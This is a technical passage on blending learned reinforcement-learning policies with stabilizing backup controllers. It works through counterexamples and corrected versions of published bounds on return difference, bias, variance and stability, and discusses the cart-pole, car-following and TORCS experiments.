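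It is easy to go wrong about this when the weight varies from state to state, as it does in the averaging method of Tian and colleagues. Their Theorem 1 states that, for a run starting in state s, the expected returns of the blend and the backup controller differ by at most

|S| × ((1 − γ)L_R + γL_P R_max)/(1 − γ)² × (1 − w(s))Δ(s).

Here |S| is the number of states, R_max is the largest absolute reward, and Δ(s) is the distance between the two actions proposed in s. The constants L_R and L_P limit how fast the reward and the next-state probabilities can change with the action. The formula includes only the weight in s. Tian and colleagues conclude that in a little-explored state, where the weight is still near 1, a poor learned policy has limited impact on the return.

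A system with two states, *start* and *work*, shows that the theorem is false as stated. In *start*, every action earns 0 and leads to *work*. The system then stays in *work* forever, where each action a between 0 and 1 earns 1 − a. The backup controller always chooses 0 and the learned policy always chooses 1. In this example, w = 1 in *start* and w = 0 in *work*.

For a run from *start*, the theorem's bound is zero, but the actual difference in return is 99 at γ = 0.99. The backup controller receives a reward of 1 at every step after the first, for a return of γ/(1 − γ), while the blend receives no reward. The example satisfies all the theorem's assumptions, with L_R = 1 and L_P = 0. The bound also fails when the weight is slightly below 1. With w = 0.999 in *start*, the bound is 0.2 and the difference is still 99.

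The mistake is in the appendix proof, which compares the rewards under the two policies using a weighted sum over all states. The proof then replaces this sum with |S| times the difference in the single state s, and does the same for the transition probabilities. This replacement is valid if the difference in s is at least as large as in any other state, but not in general.

What the theorem needs is the largest value of (1 − w)Δ over all states that the system can reach. With that change, the performance difference lemma gives a stronger result. The advantage of the blended action is at most L_R + γL_P R_max/(1 − γ) times (1 − w)Δ in size, and summing over the discounted steps multiplies this by 1/(1 − γ). So the difference in return is at most

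((1 − γ)L_R + γL_P R_max)/(1 − γ)² × max (1 − w)Δ,

and the factor |S| disappears. In the two-state example this gives 100, just above the true difference of 99.

The corrected theorem still supports part of the argument. Tian and colleagues start training with a weight close to 1 in *every* state, so the blend's return is initially close to the backup controller's. Once the weight has fallen in the well-explored states, a high weight in another state limits how far the action deviates there, but not how far behaviour deviates in later steps.

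The bound is also vacuous for many machines because L_P is infinite. If a cart responds deterministically, two slightly different forces lead to two different states, and the total variation distance between them is 1, as it is between two different fixed actions.

### Averaging on a system that corrects its errors

For averaging, tracking the distance between states therefore makes more sense. An example is a linear system in which the backup controller, acting alone, shrinks any error to at most r times its size at each step, with r below 1. The units are chosen so that one unit of action moves the next state by at most one unit.

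Let e_t be the distance at step t between the blended system's state and the one that the backup controller alone would have reached from the same start. Because the system is linear, the learned policy's contributions add up, and the one-step bound on averaging gives

e_{t+1} ≤ r e_t + (1 − w)D,

where D is the largest distance between the two proposals. Starting from e₀ = 0,

e_t ≤ (1 − w)D(1 + r + r² + … + r^(t−1)) ≤ (1 − w)D/(1 − r).

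With r = 0.9, w = 0.8 and D = 1, the state is never more than 0.2/0.1 = 2 away from where the backup controller would have taken it, however long the run lasts. Under random mixing, the same weight gave practically no protection over a run. The difference comes from the assumptions that the learned action is never far from the backup action and that the effects of old errors fade over time.

The bound grows as this correction weakens, from 20 at r = 0.99 to 200 at r = 0.999. At r = 1 the system corrects nothing, so the deviation can grow by 0.2 per step, reaching 100 after 500 steps and continuing to grow without limit.

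A system reaches the bound only if the learned policy keeps pushing in the same direction. If the gap between the proposals were +1 or −1 at random at each step, the deviation at r = 0.9 would have a standard deviation of only about 0.46. But a learned policy reacts to the state and may well err the same way every time, so it is safer to treat its contribution as an arbitrary disturbance. *Online Control with Adversarial Disturbances* (Agarwal, Bullins and colleagues, 2019) models the outside forces on a linear system this way.

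Many stable systems do not shrink every error at every step. To straighten a leaning pole, for example, the cart may first have to move away from the centre. For a numerical example, suppose an error has two components, p and q, and each step changes p to 0.9p + q and q to 0.9q. An error that starts entirely in q grows to nearly four times its size before it dies away. Agarwal and colleagues' definition of stability allows for this temporary growth with a constant κ, and the deviation bound becomes κ²(1 − w)D/(1 − r). With κ = 3, the limit of 2 rises to 18.

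The result extends to nonlinear systems in which the effects of past actions fade in the same way. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, define a form of stability in which a difference in action k steps ago changes the current state by at most Cρ^k times the size of that difference, with ρ below 1. If the system under the backup controller is stable in this sense, the state under the blended policy deviates by at most C(1 − w)D/(1 − ρ).

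In all these versions, D has to hold in every state that the *blended* system visits, not only along the backup controller's own path. Suppose that in the linear example with r = 0.9 the gap between the two controllers is zero at the target, but at a distance x from it the learned policy pushes outwards by an extra 0.6x. With w = 0.8, an error then changes by a factor of 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 1.02 per step, so any small disturbance grows about 20,000-fold in 500 steps.

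Simchowitz and colleagues prove that this can happen to policies that learn by copying an expert. On some systems that are stable both with and without the expert, every smooth, deterministic imitator can have an error that is tiny on the expert's states but grows by 5% per step, up to a ceiling, when the imitator is in control. In their simulation of such a system, random actions and no action at all both caused larger initial errors than the learned policies did. But those errors did not build up, and both approaches did better over the whole run than every learned policy tested.

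## Bias and variance under a fixed weight

Blending affects what the policy learns, because its training data comes from running the blend. The *variance* is how much the resulting policy differs between training runs because of random seeds and sampled data. The *bias* is the distance between the blended policy and the optimal one after learning has converged.

Cheng and colleagues state in their Theorem 1 that, for a fixed weight, blending multiplies the variance by 1/(1 + λ)², which is (1 − w)², and that the bias is at most λ/(1 + λ), or w, times the distance between the backup controller and the optimal policy. The variance result holds for a single training step under one strong assumption. The bias bound is false for averaged actions, although similar bounds hold.

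### The variance of one training step

Let θ be the policy's parameters, α the learning rate and g the gradient that the learner estimates from a sample of runs, so that one training step changes the parameters to θ + αg. For small α, the learned action v in a given state changes by about α(dv/dθ)g. Training runs with the same θ but different samples get different values of g, so the variance of the new action is about

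α² (dv/dθ) Var(g) (dv/dθ)ᵀ.

The executed action is wu + (1 − w)v, where u is the backup action and v is the learned policy's action. Because u is the same in every training run, it adds no variance, and weighting v by 1 − w multiplies its variance by (1 − w)². At λ = 4, or w = 0.8, the executed action has 4% of the variance of v, or a fifth of its standard deviation.

Cheng and colleagues' proof assumes that Var(g) is the same with and without blending. But the blend visits different states and earns different rewards, so its gradient estimates also differ. They may well be less noisy if the backup controller keeps the runs steady. They could also be less informative, because the learned policy has less influence on what happens. The true reduction in variance can therefore be larger or smaller than the theorem implies.

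The comparison also holds the learning rate fixed. An unblended learner with a fifth of the learning rate would also have its variance per step reduced to 4%. In both cases the expected change in the executed action also shrinks to a fifth, so the step is no less noisy relative to the progress it makes. In their conference slides, Cheng and colleagues limit the claim to individual steps, describing the result as a reduction in the variance from each policy gradient step.

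At any point in training, the spread of the executed actions in a state is exactly 1 − w times the spread of the learned actions, whatever caused it. Blending therefore has an advantage over a lower learning rate, because it also scales down differences due to the random starting parameters, which a lower learning rate does not reduce. But whether the executed actions end up closer together than they would without blending depends on how far apart the learned actions have become.

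Cheng and colleagues note that the theorem applies to the policy, not the reward. For example, suppose the reward is −(a − 1)², the backup action is 0, and two training runs produce learned actions of 0.9 and 1.1. Without blending, both earn −0.01. With λ = 4, the same two policies execute 0.18 and 0.22 and earn about −0.67 and −0.61. Blending reduces the gap between the actions from 0.2 to 0.04 but increases the gap between the rewards from 0 to about 0.06. The bias also makes both rewards much lower.

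### The bias bound and its proof

Cheng and colleagues measure bias by the total variation distance between the blended policy and the optimal policy, which may be only locally optimal. Let D be the total variation distance between the backup controller and the optimal policy. Their upper bound on the bias after convergence is wD, and their lower bound is

D − (1 − w) × (distance between the learned policy and the backup controller).

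For the upper bound, the proof supposes that the learned policy has converged to the optimum. It then writes the blend's action probabilities as w times the backup's probabilities plus 1 − w times the optimal ones. For an event with probability p under the backup controller and q under the optimal policy, this gives

wp + (1 − w)q − q = w(p − q),

and the largest such difference is wD.

This is correct for random mixing, but the algorithm in the paper averages actions. Suppose the backup action is always 0, the optimal action is always 1, and λ = 1. Then D = 1 and the bound on the bias is 0.5. The blend always executes 0.5, which the optimal policy never does, so the total variation distance between the two policies is 1. If the weight is reduced to w = 0.001, the blend executes 0.999 and the bound falls to 0.001, but the distance is still 1.

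The lower bound fails as well. If the learned policy in this example outputs 2, the blend executes (0 + 2)/2 = 1, which is optimal. The bias is then 0, but the lower bound is 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.

The proof of the upper bound has a further gap, because a learner trained as part of a blend need not converge to the policy that would be optimal without blending. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that the unblended optimum is still available to the learner, so the bias can only be smaller than the bound. However, that only shows that the learner can achieve at least as high a return, and it may do so with a policy further from the optimum.

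For example, suppose a vehicle is approaching an obstacle and, as before, steering 30° right is optimal but the backup controller steers 30° left. At w = 0.5, blending in the optimal policy sends the vehicle straight ahead, 30° from the optimal heading, and it crashes. If the learned policy cannot steer more than 30° either way, the blend can only reach headings between 30° left and straight ahead. The obstacle extends 20° to the left, so a learner that maximises the blend's return will choose a blended heading at least that far left. This avoids the crash but is at least 50° from the optimal heading.

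### Bounds that hold

Under random mixing, the bias equals its upper bound, wD, if the learned policy has converged to the optimum. Changing the learned policy cannot reduce the bias much, since the backup controller still acts with probability w. If the backup always takes an action that the optimal policy never takes, the bias is at least w for any learned policy.

The bias can also be larger than the weight w. Suppose the best plan for a car is to overtake, but the backup controller may take over at any step and brake. A learner that expects these interruptions may do better not to start overtaking at all. The blended policy then differs from the optimal one even in the steps where the learned policy acts.

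For averaging, the distance between actions is a better measure than total variation. With optimal action a*, subtracting a* from the averaging formula gives

a − a* = w(u − a*) + (1 − w)(v − a*).

The executed action's error is the weighted mean of the two proposals' errors. If the learned policy has converged to the optimum, its error is zero, and the executed action's distance from the optimal action a* equals w|u − a*|, where w is the backup controller's weight and u is its proposed action. In the example with λ = 1, this distance is 0.5, the same value that Cheng and colleagues' bound gives for total variation.

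Tian and colleagues also use action distances. The first part of their Theorem 3 is the lower bound

|a − a*| ≥ |u − a*| − (1 − w)|u − v|.

This bound follows from the triangle inequality, because the executed action is exactly (1 − w)|u − v| away from the backup action. It holds for any learned policy and has the same form as Cheng and colleagues' lower bound. With u = 0, a* = 1 and w = 0.8, a learned action of 1 gives a bound of 0.8, which equals the actual distance from the optimal action. A learned action of 5 gives a bound of 0, and the blend executes the optimal action.

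In the second part of the theorem, Tian and colleagues show that the bias can vanish completely, even in total variation, assuming that the learned policy converges to a unique optimum. The best weight is then w = 0, since any other weight would pull the action away from the optimum. In their analysis, the bias therefore vanishes only because the backup controller no longer affects the action.

Even with action averaging, total variation can be a sensible measure of bias if the optimal policy is itself random, as in Tian and colleagues' theorem. It then includes differences in noise as well as in the mean. If the optimal policy is Gaussian and a blend with w = 0.8 has the same mean but a fifth of the standard deviation, the total variation distance is about 0.65. The blend may still perform as well or better if the noise served only for exploration.

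### A learner that compensates

A learned policy can cancel the effect of the backup controller by exaggerating. To make the executed action equal to a*, it has to output

v = (a* − wu)/(1 − w) = (1 + λ)a* − λu.

If the policy outputs this in every state, the blend behaves optimally at any fixed weight below 1. The following table shows the effect of λ for a backup action of 0 and an optimal action of 1:

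| λ | w | Policy variance after one step, relative to no blending | Distance from the optimum if the learned action is 1 | Learned action that removes the bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 25% | 0.5 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 4% | 0.8 | 5 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 1% | 0.9 | 10 |

Limits on the learned action restrict how much of the bias the learner can remove. If the software clips the learned force on the cart-pole to between −10 and 10, then at λ = 4 the blend can execute any force within 2 of 0.8u. When the backup force is 0 and the optimal force is 1.5, the learner can remove the bias by outputting 7.5. If the optimal force is 5, it would need to output 25, but the clipping limits it to 10. The executed force is then 2, leaving an error of 3, compared with an error of 4 if the learner had output 5.

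The bias may vanish near the balanced position, where small forces are probably enough, and persist where the pole needs a hard push. The width of the reachable range is 2(1 − w) times the limit on the learned force, so a weight close to 1 leaves little room for compensation.

Removing the bias also removes the closeness to the backup controller. The executed action cannot be close to both the backup action u and the optimal action a* when they are far apart, because its distances from them must add up to at least |u − a*|. If u and a* are 5 apart, a blend that always stays within 2 of u must be at least 3 from a*. A designer who added the backup controller for safety therefore intends some of the bias in Theorem 1. Compensation removes this intended bias too, and only the limits on the learned action prevent that.

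### Which action the learner is trained on

Whether the learner compensates depends on how the training software handles the two actions. Cheng and colleagues' main algorithm is DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient). It trains a second network, the *critic*, to estimate the return of an action in a given state, then shifts the policy towards actions with higher estimated returns.

Suppose the software stores the executed actions and uses the critic to rate the learned policy's own proposals. The policy then moves towards a*, the action that would be best without blending, and the blend keeps its full bias. At w = 0.8, the executed forces also cover only a fifth of the range of possible proposals, so the critic has to extrapolate to the rest.

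If the software stores the *proposals* instead, the blending becomes part of the environment for the learner. With u = 0 and w = 0.8, the critic learns that a proposal of 5 has the effect of a force of 1. If the best force is 1, the policy will then propose 5 to compensate for the blending. The same happens if the software stores the executed actions but evaluates the critic at the blended action.

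Tian and colleagues use the first arrangement. Their critic learns from executed actions, but the policy update uses the critic's value for the learned action alone. Only the weight update uses the blended action. Cao and colleagues train on the return of the executed action, which gives their learner an incentive to compensate for the blending.

It is unclear from Cheng and colleagues' paper whether the learner in their method compensates for the backup controller. Their algorithm runs the blend and stores each state, action, reward and next state. The stored action has the same symbol that the paper uses elsewhere for the action the system receives, which suggests that the algorithm stores the executed action and that, with DDPG, the learner does not compensate. The proof of the bias bound likewise assumes a learned policy that the backup controller has not influenced. But in the proof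 of Lemma 1, the learner maximises the return of the blend, and a learner that did this would compensate. The only further detail in the slides is that the learner trains as before, on samples from the new distribution.

The choice matters even more for PPO (proximal policy optimization) and TRPO (trust region policy optimization), which the paper also uses. These algorithms raise the probability of actions that turned out better than expected, and the calculation assumes the current policy sampled those actions. Suppose a policy proposes forces around 5 and the blend executes forces around 1, which work well. If the software treats the executed forces as the policy's own, training will move the policy from 5 towards 1. The executed force will then fall towards 0.2, away from the value that worked.

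*Assuring Safety under Uncertainty in Learning-Based Control Systems* (Cheng, 2021) describes a similar distortion of the policy gradient for safety filters, which change an action only if it is unsafe. For example, if a learned policy proposes driving into an obstacle, the filter steers around it. The next update should start from the safe manoeuvre, but a standard algorithm starts from the policy that proposed the collision. To correct this, Cheng trains another network to reproduce the filter's earlier corrections and adds that network's output to the learned action, so that learning continues from the system's actual behaviour. The thesis also repeats Theorem 1 and its proof without correction.

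*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (2020) analyses filters that replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. It shows mathematically that the correct gradient contains a matrix describing how the executed action responds to the proposal, and that leaving this matrix out generally biases the gradient. For averaging with a fixed weight w, the matrix is (1 − w) times the identity, so omitting it rescales the gradient without changing its direction, as long as the critic rates the executed action.

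Averaging is also easier to learn through than such a filter, because a filter maps many different unsafe proposals to the same executed action, and the critic gives them the same value. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) illustrates how a policy can then settle on an unsafe proposal, and finds that penalising unsafe proposals improves convergence. Under averaging, different proposals always lead to different executed actions unless the software clips them. If the weight and the backup controller are fixed, storing the proposals therefore gives the correct gradient for the blend's return without special treatment.

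### The variance after many steps

Compensation also undoes much of the variance reduction. To see this, take a machine with one state and a reward of −(a − a*)², and let the learner follow the gradient of the blend's reward plus random noise ξ of fixed variance. The error e = a − a* of the executed action then changes at each training step to

(1 − 2α(1 − w)²)e + α(1 − w)ξ.

At w = 0.8, blending reduces the noise in each step to a fifth, but it reduces the pull towards the optimum to a twenty-fifth. Errors are smaller when they arise and last much longer. With α = 0.01 and training runs that start from the same policy, the variance of the executed action, as a percentage of its value without blending, is:

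| Training steps | Variance relative to no blending |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4% |
| 100 | 15% |
| 1,000 | 79% |
| No limit | 99% |

This calculation uses the theorem's assumption that the gradient noise is the same in both cases. In the long run, blending leaves the variance of the executed action almost unchanged, but the learned proposals vary about 25 times as much as they would without it.

If the learner instead moves towards a* as though there were no blending, the variance of its proposals does not depend on w. The variance of the executed action then stays at 4%, and its distance from the optimum stays at 0.8|u − a*|, however long training lasts. So in this example, a learner with no action limits either keeps both the low variance and the full bias or loses both. Real training runs often stop well before convergence, when a compensating learner may still have much of the variance reduction.

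### The experiments of 2019

Cheng and colleagues tested their method on three control problems, each with several fixed values of λ. Because deep reinforcement learning often fails to converge in practice, they reported rewards rather than bias, so the experiments do not test the bias bound.

On the cart-pole, the backup controller could already balance the pole despite its inaccurate model. Each λ had six training runs with different random seeds. DDPG alone was unreliable on this task. In Cheng's thesis, one of six unblended runs that differed only in their seeds never improved.

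Blending gave higher rewards, less variation between runs, and faster learning. The best value of λ was about 4. Values well below that gave poor and highly variable rewards. At larger values the variance kept falling, but so did the reward, because the learned policy had too little influence to improve on the backup controller. Training the network first to imitate the backup controller and then letting it learn without blending gave lower rewards and high variance.

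The second problem used recordings from a chain of cars on an eight-mile stretch of single-lane public road. The learner controlled the acceleration of the fourth car in a chain of five, to save fuel without getting too close to the cars in front and behind. The penalty was 100 divided by the gap for any gap below 10, plus another 50 for a gap of 2 or less. Cheng and colleagues cut the recordings into ten-second pieces of 100 data points each and again trained with six seeds per λ. The other cars' movements came from the recordings, so the car behind presumably did not react to the controlled car.

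The best λ here was about 5. The learner did much worse with little blending, which Cheng and colleagues attribute to too little data for such a large range of possible policies. On their conference poster, they go further and say that learning from this fixed dataset required the regularization.

The crude backup controller either accelerated at 2.5 or braked at 5, depending on the gaps and relative speeds. At λ = 5, a learned policy would have to output an acceleration of 25 to cancel the braking completely. If its outputs stayed within the backup's range, the blend would still brake at 3.75 or more. The blend's potential fuel savings therefore depended heavily on the range of the learned acceleration.

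The third problem was driving in TORCS (The Open Racing Car Simulator). The policy received 29 sensor readings and controlled acceleration, steering and braking. Its backup was a set of simple feedback controllers that could drive a full lap, but not quickly. Each λ had five training runs on a single track, and laps timed out after 150 seconds. Because lap times are a rare signal to learn from, the training reward instead favoured speed along the track and penalised sideways motion and distance from the centre. The results show improvements in lap time over the backup controller. Intermediate fixed weights did well with DDPG, but a weight that adapted during the run did best.

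Only the cart-pole experiment used a backup controller with a stability analysis. The other two experiments are evidence about learning with a helpful but unverified controller.

Cheng and colleagues repeated the cart-pole and car-following experiments with PPO and TRPO, and intermediate values of λ again gave the best results. For TORCS, they write in the main text that the PPO and TRPO results are different and refer to Appendix G. The appendix contains no such results, because neither algorithm ever completed a lap during training without blending. The missing comparison might have been the most informative one. The backup controller could complete a lap by itself, so a blend with a large λ probably could too, even with PPO or TRPO.

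The experiments on three quite different tasks support the practical claim that an intermediate weight can make training more reliable. They are weaker evidence for the variance formula, because the reported variance in reward is calculated over all episodes and all training runs, so it includes improvement within each run as well as differences between runs. The number of runs is also small. For normally distributed results, a 95% confidence interval for a variance estimated from six runs extends from about 0.4 to 6 times the estimate.

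The lower variance in reward also has a simpler explanation. If the learned action has limits, a blend with w = 0.8 can never depart far from a controller that already works, so even an unsuccessful training run usually produces a tolerable policy. This explanation depends on the quality of the backup controller, which does not appear in the variance formula. Cheng and colleagues' poster lists as an open problem how poor a backup controller can be and still help learning.

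## Stability under a fixed weight

The backup controller's stability proof does not cover its blend with a learned policy, but Cheng and colleagues argue that a robust backup controller still keeps the blended system near the target. *Equipping Black-Box Policies with Model-Based Advice for Stable Nonlinear Control* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2022) proves that the average of two stabilizing controllers can be unstable. The two results are compatible because they make different assumptions about the learned policy, though both need small corrections.

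### The learned policy as a disturbance

Engineers often design controllers to cope with unpredictable disturbances, such as gusts of wind. Cheng and colleagues treat the learned policy as another such disturbance. If u is the backup action and v is the learned action, the machine behaves as if the backup controller had full control and a disturbance added (1 − w)(v − u) to its action.

Their backup controller comes from *H-infinity control*, a design method that minimises the worst effect a disturbance can have on chosen quantities, such as the angle of a pole. Near the target, they write the dynamics as

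ṡ = As + Ba + d,

where ṡ is the rate of change of the state s. The matrices A and B come from a linear model, and d is everything the model gets wrong or leaves out. The design method solves a matrix equation for P, which supplies both the backup action u = −BᵀPs and the Lyapunov function V = sᵀPs.

Lemma 2 of the paper states that V falls whenever

2sᵀP(d + (1 − w)B(v − u)) < sᵀQs.

The left side is the amount that the model error and the learned policy add to V, and the right side is the decrease from the backup controller. Here Q = CᵀC + PB₁B₁ᵀP/ζ², where C selects the quantities to keep small, B₁ describes how disturbances enter, and ζ is the factor by which the controller reduces them. The proof omits a further decrease of |u|², the squared size of the backup action, so the lemma holds but is more cautious than necessary.

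Theorem 2 converts this into a distance from the target. Suppose that d is never larger than E and that the two proposals are never more than D apart. The left side then grows at most in proportion to the distance |s|, while the right side is at least σ|s|², where σ is the smallest eigenvalue of Q. Far enough out the square is larger, so V falls at every distance greater than

R = (2‖P‖E + 2(1 − w)‖PB‖D)/σ.

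Here, ‖P‖ is the largest eigenvalue of P, and ‖PB‖ measures how strongly an action can change V. The model-error term does not contain w, so it remains even if the backup controller has nearly all the weight. The other term is proportional to the learned share, 1 − w, and to the largest difference between the two actions. A more robust backup controller has a larger σ, which reduces both terms.

A system with one state variable makes the formula concrete. Let ṡ = s + a + d, so that the state drifts away from zero without control, and let the backup action be −4s. With suitable design settings P = 4 and Q = 8, and the radius is simply R = E + (1 − w)D. The blended system follows ṡ = −3s + (1 − w)(v − u) + d, so in the long run it actually stays within a third of R. For E = 0.1 and D = 5:

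| Backup weight w | Radius R from the theorem | Actual worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1 | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 2.6 | 0.87 |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.37 |
| 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.03 |

The radius is finite even at w = 0, when the learned policy acts alone, because the limit on D already forces it to resemble the backup controller far from the target. At s = 10, the backup action is −40, so the learned action must lie between −45 and −35. Much of the guarantee therefore comes from the assumption about D rather than from the blending.

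The theorem's comparisons also keep everything else fixed. A learner that fully compensates for blending at w = 0.8 proposes actions five times as far from the backup action, which makes D five times as large and cancels the benefit of the weight. The model error can also depend on the weight. For example, if the model has the wrong mass for the cart, its error grows with the force. A more robust design changes P as well as σ, and may increase D by using larger backup forces.

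### Falling energy does not mean shrinking distance

Cheng and colleagues end their proof by concluding that the system never leaves the ball of radius R, because V falls everywhere outside it. This does not follow, since the state can move away from the target while V falls.

The ball in the theorem is not forward invariant in general. For example, suppose a cart without a pole has position p and velocity q, and its acceleration equals the applied force. The backup force −0.1p − q is an H-infinity design for suitable settings, with V = 0.05p² + 0.2pq + q². The cart starts at p = 0.8 and q = 0.6, at distance 1 from the target in state space. Even if the learned policy agrees with the backup controller and the model is perfect, the cart moves out to p = 1.2 before turning back. V falls from 0.488 to 0.072 over this time, while the distance grows from 1 to 1.2. The system is linear, so a cart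 that starts in the same direction on the edge of a ball of any radius R reaches a distance of 1.2R, outside the ball.

The sets that the state cannot leave are ellipsoids of the form V ≤ c. The smallest one that contains the ball has c = λ_max R², and its furthest point lies at a distance of

R × √(λ_max/λ_min),

where λ_max and λ_min are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of P. For the cart they are about 1.01 and 0.040, so the ellipsoid extends about five times as far as the ball. This factor allows for temporary growth, like the constant κ in the deviation bound for linear systems. It also depends on the choice of units, because the distance combines metres with metres per second.

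The ellipsoid must also fit inside the region where the limits E and D hold, and the system must start in a level set of V that lies within that region. Otherwise the system might leave the region before V has fallen far enough. Cheng and colleagues write that all states in the region converge, which is true if the region is itself a level set of V, but not in general.

With these corrections the theorem is sound. It guarantees that the system ends up near the target, but not that it converges to it. In the one-variable example with w = 0.8 and no model error, a learned policy that always proposes 5 more than the backup controller holds the state at 1/3.

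### The cart-pole measurements

For several values of λ, Cheng and colleagues recorded their simulated cart-pole's largest deviation from the balanced position over all training episodes. This deviation shrank in both position and angle as λ increased, even though the backup controller relied on an inaccurate model.

This result agrees with the direction of the theorem but does not test the size it predicts, because the paper does not compare the measured region with a calculated value of R. The paper also reports that the system stayed within its region throughout training, but the region is defined by the largest observed deviation, so it automatically contains every observed state. The force limits alone would suggest some shrinkage. Both forces lie between −10 and 10, so the learned policy can move the executed force at most 4 from the backup force at λ = 4, and at most 2 at λ = 9.

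A smaller region can limit task performance. Cheng and colleagues point out that the best trajectory may lie outside the region, and the learner then cannot find it without a lower λ.

### Two stabilizing controllers with an unstable average

Now take a system with two state variables, x and y, that moves in discrete steps. The backup controller takes (x, y) to (4y, 0) and the learned policy takes it to (0, 4x). Their closed-loop matrices, which multiply the state at each step, are

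[[0, 4], [0, 0]] and [[0, 0], [4, 0]].

Either controller alone brings every state to zero within two steps. But at w = 0.5, the blended system takes (x, y) to (2y, 2x), and its matrix has eigenvalues 2 and −2. Starting from (1, 1), both variables double at each step and reach 1,024 after ten steps.

For a general weight w, the eigenvalues are ±4√(w(1 − w)). The blend is stable only if w is above about 0.933 or below about 0.067. At w = 0.8, the state can still grow by 60% per step.

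Switching between the controllers does not necessarily help. If they take turns, the state grows 16-fold every two steps. Under random mixing with w = 0.5, the state reaches zero as soon as the same controller acts twice in a row, which is certain to happen eventually. Until then its size quadruples at every step, so its *expected* size doubles each step.

Theorem 1 of Li and colleagues shows that this problem can arise with any linear backup controller and any weight strictly between 0 and 1. For each such combination, there is a second linear controller that stabilizes the system on its own but not when averaged with the backup at that weight. The theorem requires at least two state variables and as many independent actuators as state variables.

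As stated, the theorem excludes only backup controllers that take every state to zero in one step. It also has to exclude those that multiply every state by the same number, as a lemma in the proof does. For example, if the backup controller halves every state, the eigenvalues of the average are w/2 + (1 − w)μ, where μ is an eigenvalue under the other controller. These have magnitude less than 1 whenever μ does.

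With this correction the theorem has a short proof. Let F be the closed-loop matrix of the backup controller. Unless F is a multiple of the identity, there are perpendicular vectors m and n for which mᵀFn is not zero. Give the second controller the closed-loop matrix G = Mnmᵀ, where M is a number. Since mᵀn = 0, G² = 0, and this controller brings every state to zero in two steps. The squared eigenvalues of the average wF + (1 − w)G add up to

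w² × trace(F²) + 2w(1 − w)M × mᵀFn.

We can make this sum as large as we like by choosing M, so for some M at least one eigenvalue has magnitude greater than 1.

The theorem does not cover the cart-pole, which has four state variables and a single force. With one actuator and two state variables, the average of two stabilizing linear controllers always stabilizes the system. This is because averaging the controllers averages the coefficients of the system's characteristic polynomial, and for two state variables the coefficients that give stability form a convex set.

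With three state variables the problem returns. Suppose the actuator sets the third derivative of a position x, and the two controllers are

- backup: x‴ = −10x″ − 10x′ − 90x
- learned: x‴ = −x″ − x′ − 0.5x.

A system of this form is stable if all three coefficients (without the minus signs) are positive and the product of the first two exceeds the third. Both controllers meet this condition, because 100 > 90 and 1 > 0.5. Averaging them with equal weights gives coefficients of 5.5, 5.5 and 45.25, which do not meet it because 5.5 × 5.5 = 30.25 is less than 45.25.

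### Why the two results are compatible

The theorem of Cheng and colleagues requires a limit D on the difference between the two actions. In the example with x and y, let the action set the next state directly. The proposals are then (4y, 0) and (0, 4x), and the distance between them is four times the distance from the target, so no finite D covers all states. D = 4L covers the states within a distance L of the target, but R then grows in proportion to L. If the resulting ellipsoid does not fit inside the region, the theorem gives no guarantee.

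A limit that grows with the state can still be enough if the weight is high. Suppose that the two actions differ by at most g|s| and that there is no model error. Both sides of the inequality in Lemma 2 then grow with the square of the distance, and V falls in every state other than the target if

1 − w < σ/(2g‖PB‖).

So for any given learned policy of this kind, some weight below 1 preserves stability. Li and colleagues instead fix the weight first and then choose a learned policy that makes the blended system unstable. The closer w is to 1, the more extreme this policy has to be. A designer who knows g can choose a safe weight, but no weight below 1 is safe for every stabilizing policy that training might produce.

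Li and colleagues object to assuming a fixed D because the two policies may behave entirely differently when the state is far from the target. This objection is serious for a system without action limits, but on a cart-pole with forces from −10 to 10, D is at most 20 in every state, though the same limits restrict where the backup controller can recover the pole. Li and colleagues also see little reason to combine two policies that are already similar. This objection is weaker because D can be large as long as it is finite.

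The theorem does not cover the paper's cart-pole experiment, which combined four pre-trained policies with a backup controller designed for a cart and pole of twice the true masses. Each controller could only push left or right with a force of 10. Two of the learned policies were unstable by themselves when the pole started at a large angle, while a method that shifts weight to the backup controller during the run kept the pole up. The experiment also tested a fixed blend with w = 0.2. When its two controllers disagree, the executed force is 6 in the direction the learned policy chose, so the backup controller can weaken a bad push but cannot reverse it.

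### A shared Lyapunov function

Averaging two linear controllers is safe if the same quadratic function V(x) = xᵀPx decreases under both. √V is a norm, so if we use it to measure the size of a state, the size of an average is at most the average of the sizes. If the backup controller shrinks every state to at most 0.9 of its size and the learned policy to at most 0.95, a blend with weight w = 0.8 on the backup shrinks it to at most 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.91. The same argument holds for every weight, including one that changes at each step, and for switching and random mixing.

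Linear systems with one state variable always meet this condition. Every stabilizing controller multiplies the state by a number between −1 and 1 at each step, so V = x² decreases under all such controllers. Any average of two such numbers is also between −1 and 1. This is why the theorem of Li and colleagues needs at least two state variables.

In the example with x and y, V = x² + 20y² is a Lyapunov function for the backup controller, which lowers it by at least 20% per step. But the learned policy takes (1, 0) to (0, 4), which raises V from 1 to 320. No quadratic function is a Lyapunov function for both controllers, because their average would then be stable, and it is not.

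The same reasoning applies to a nonlinear learned policy if the next state depends linearly on the action. V is convex, so after the averaged action it is at most

w × (V after the backup action) + (1 − w) × (V after the learned action).

The learned policy does not have to lower V. If the backup controller lowers V by 20% and w = 0.8, the learned action may raise V by less than 80%, because at 80% the weighted average is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 1.8 = 1, which is no decrease. With an accurate model, a designer can check this condition state by state for a particular policy.

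### Limits on the learned part that preserve stability

Several recent designs use residual learning and restrict the correction so that a stability proof still applies. *Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection* tests its stability conditions, described earlier, on a mass moved along a line by a force limited to between −1 and 1. The learner had to imitate a deliberately harmful expert, whose commands were aggressive and noisy and failed to stabilize the mass from a substantial part of the state space. The trained policy moved towards the expert's behaviour but could still reach the target from the states where the backup controller could.

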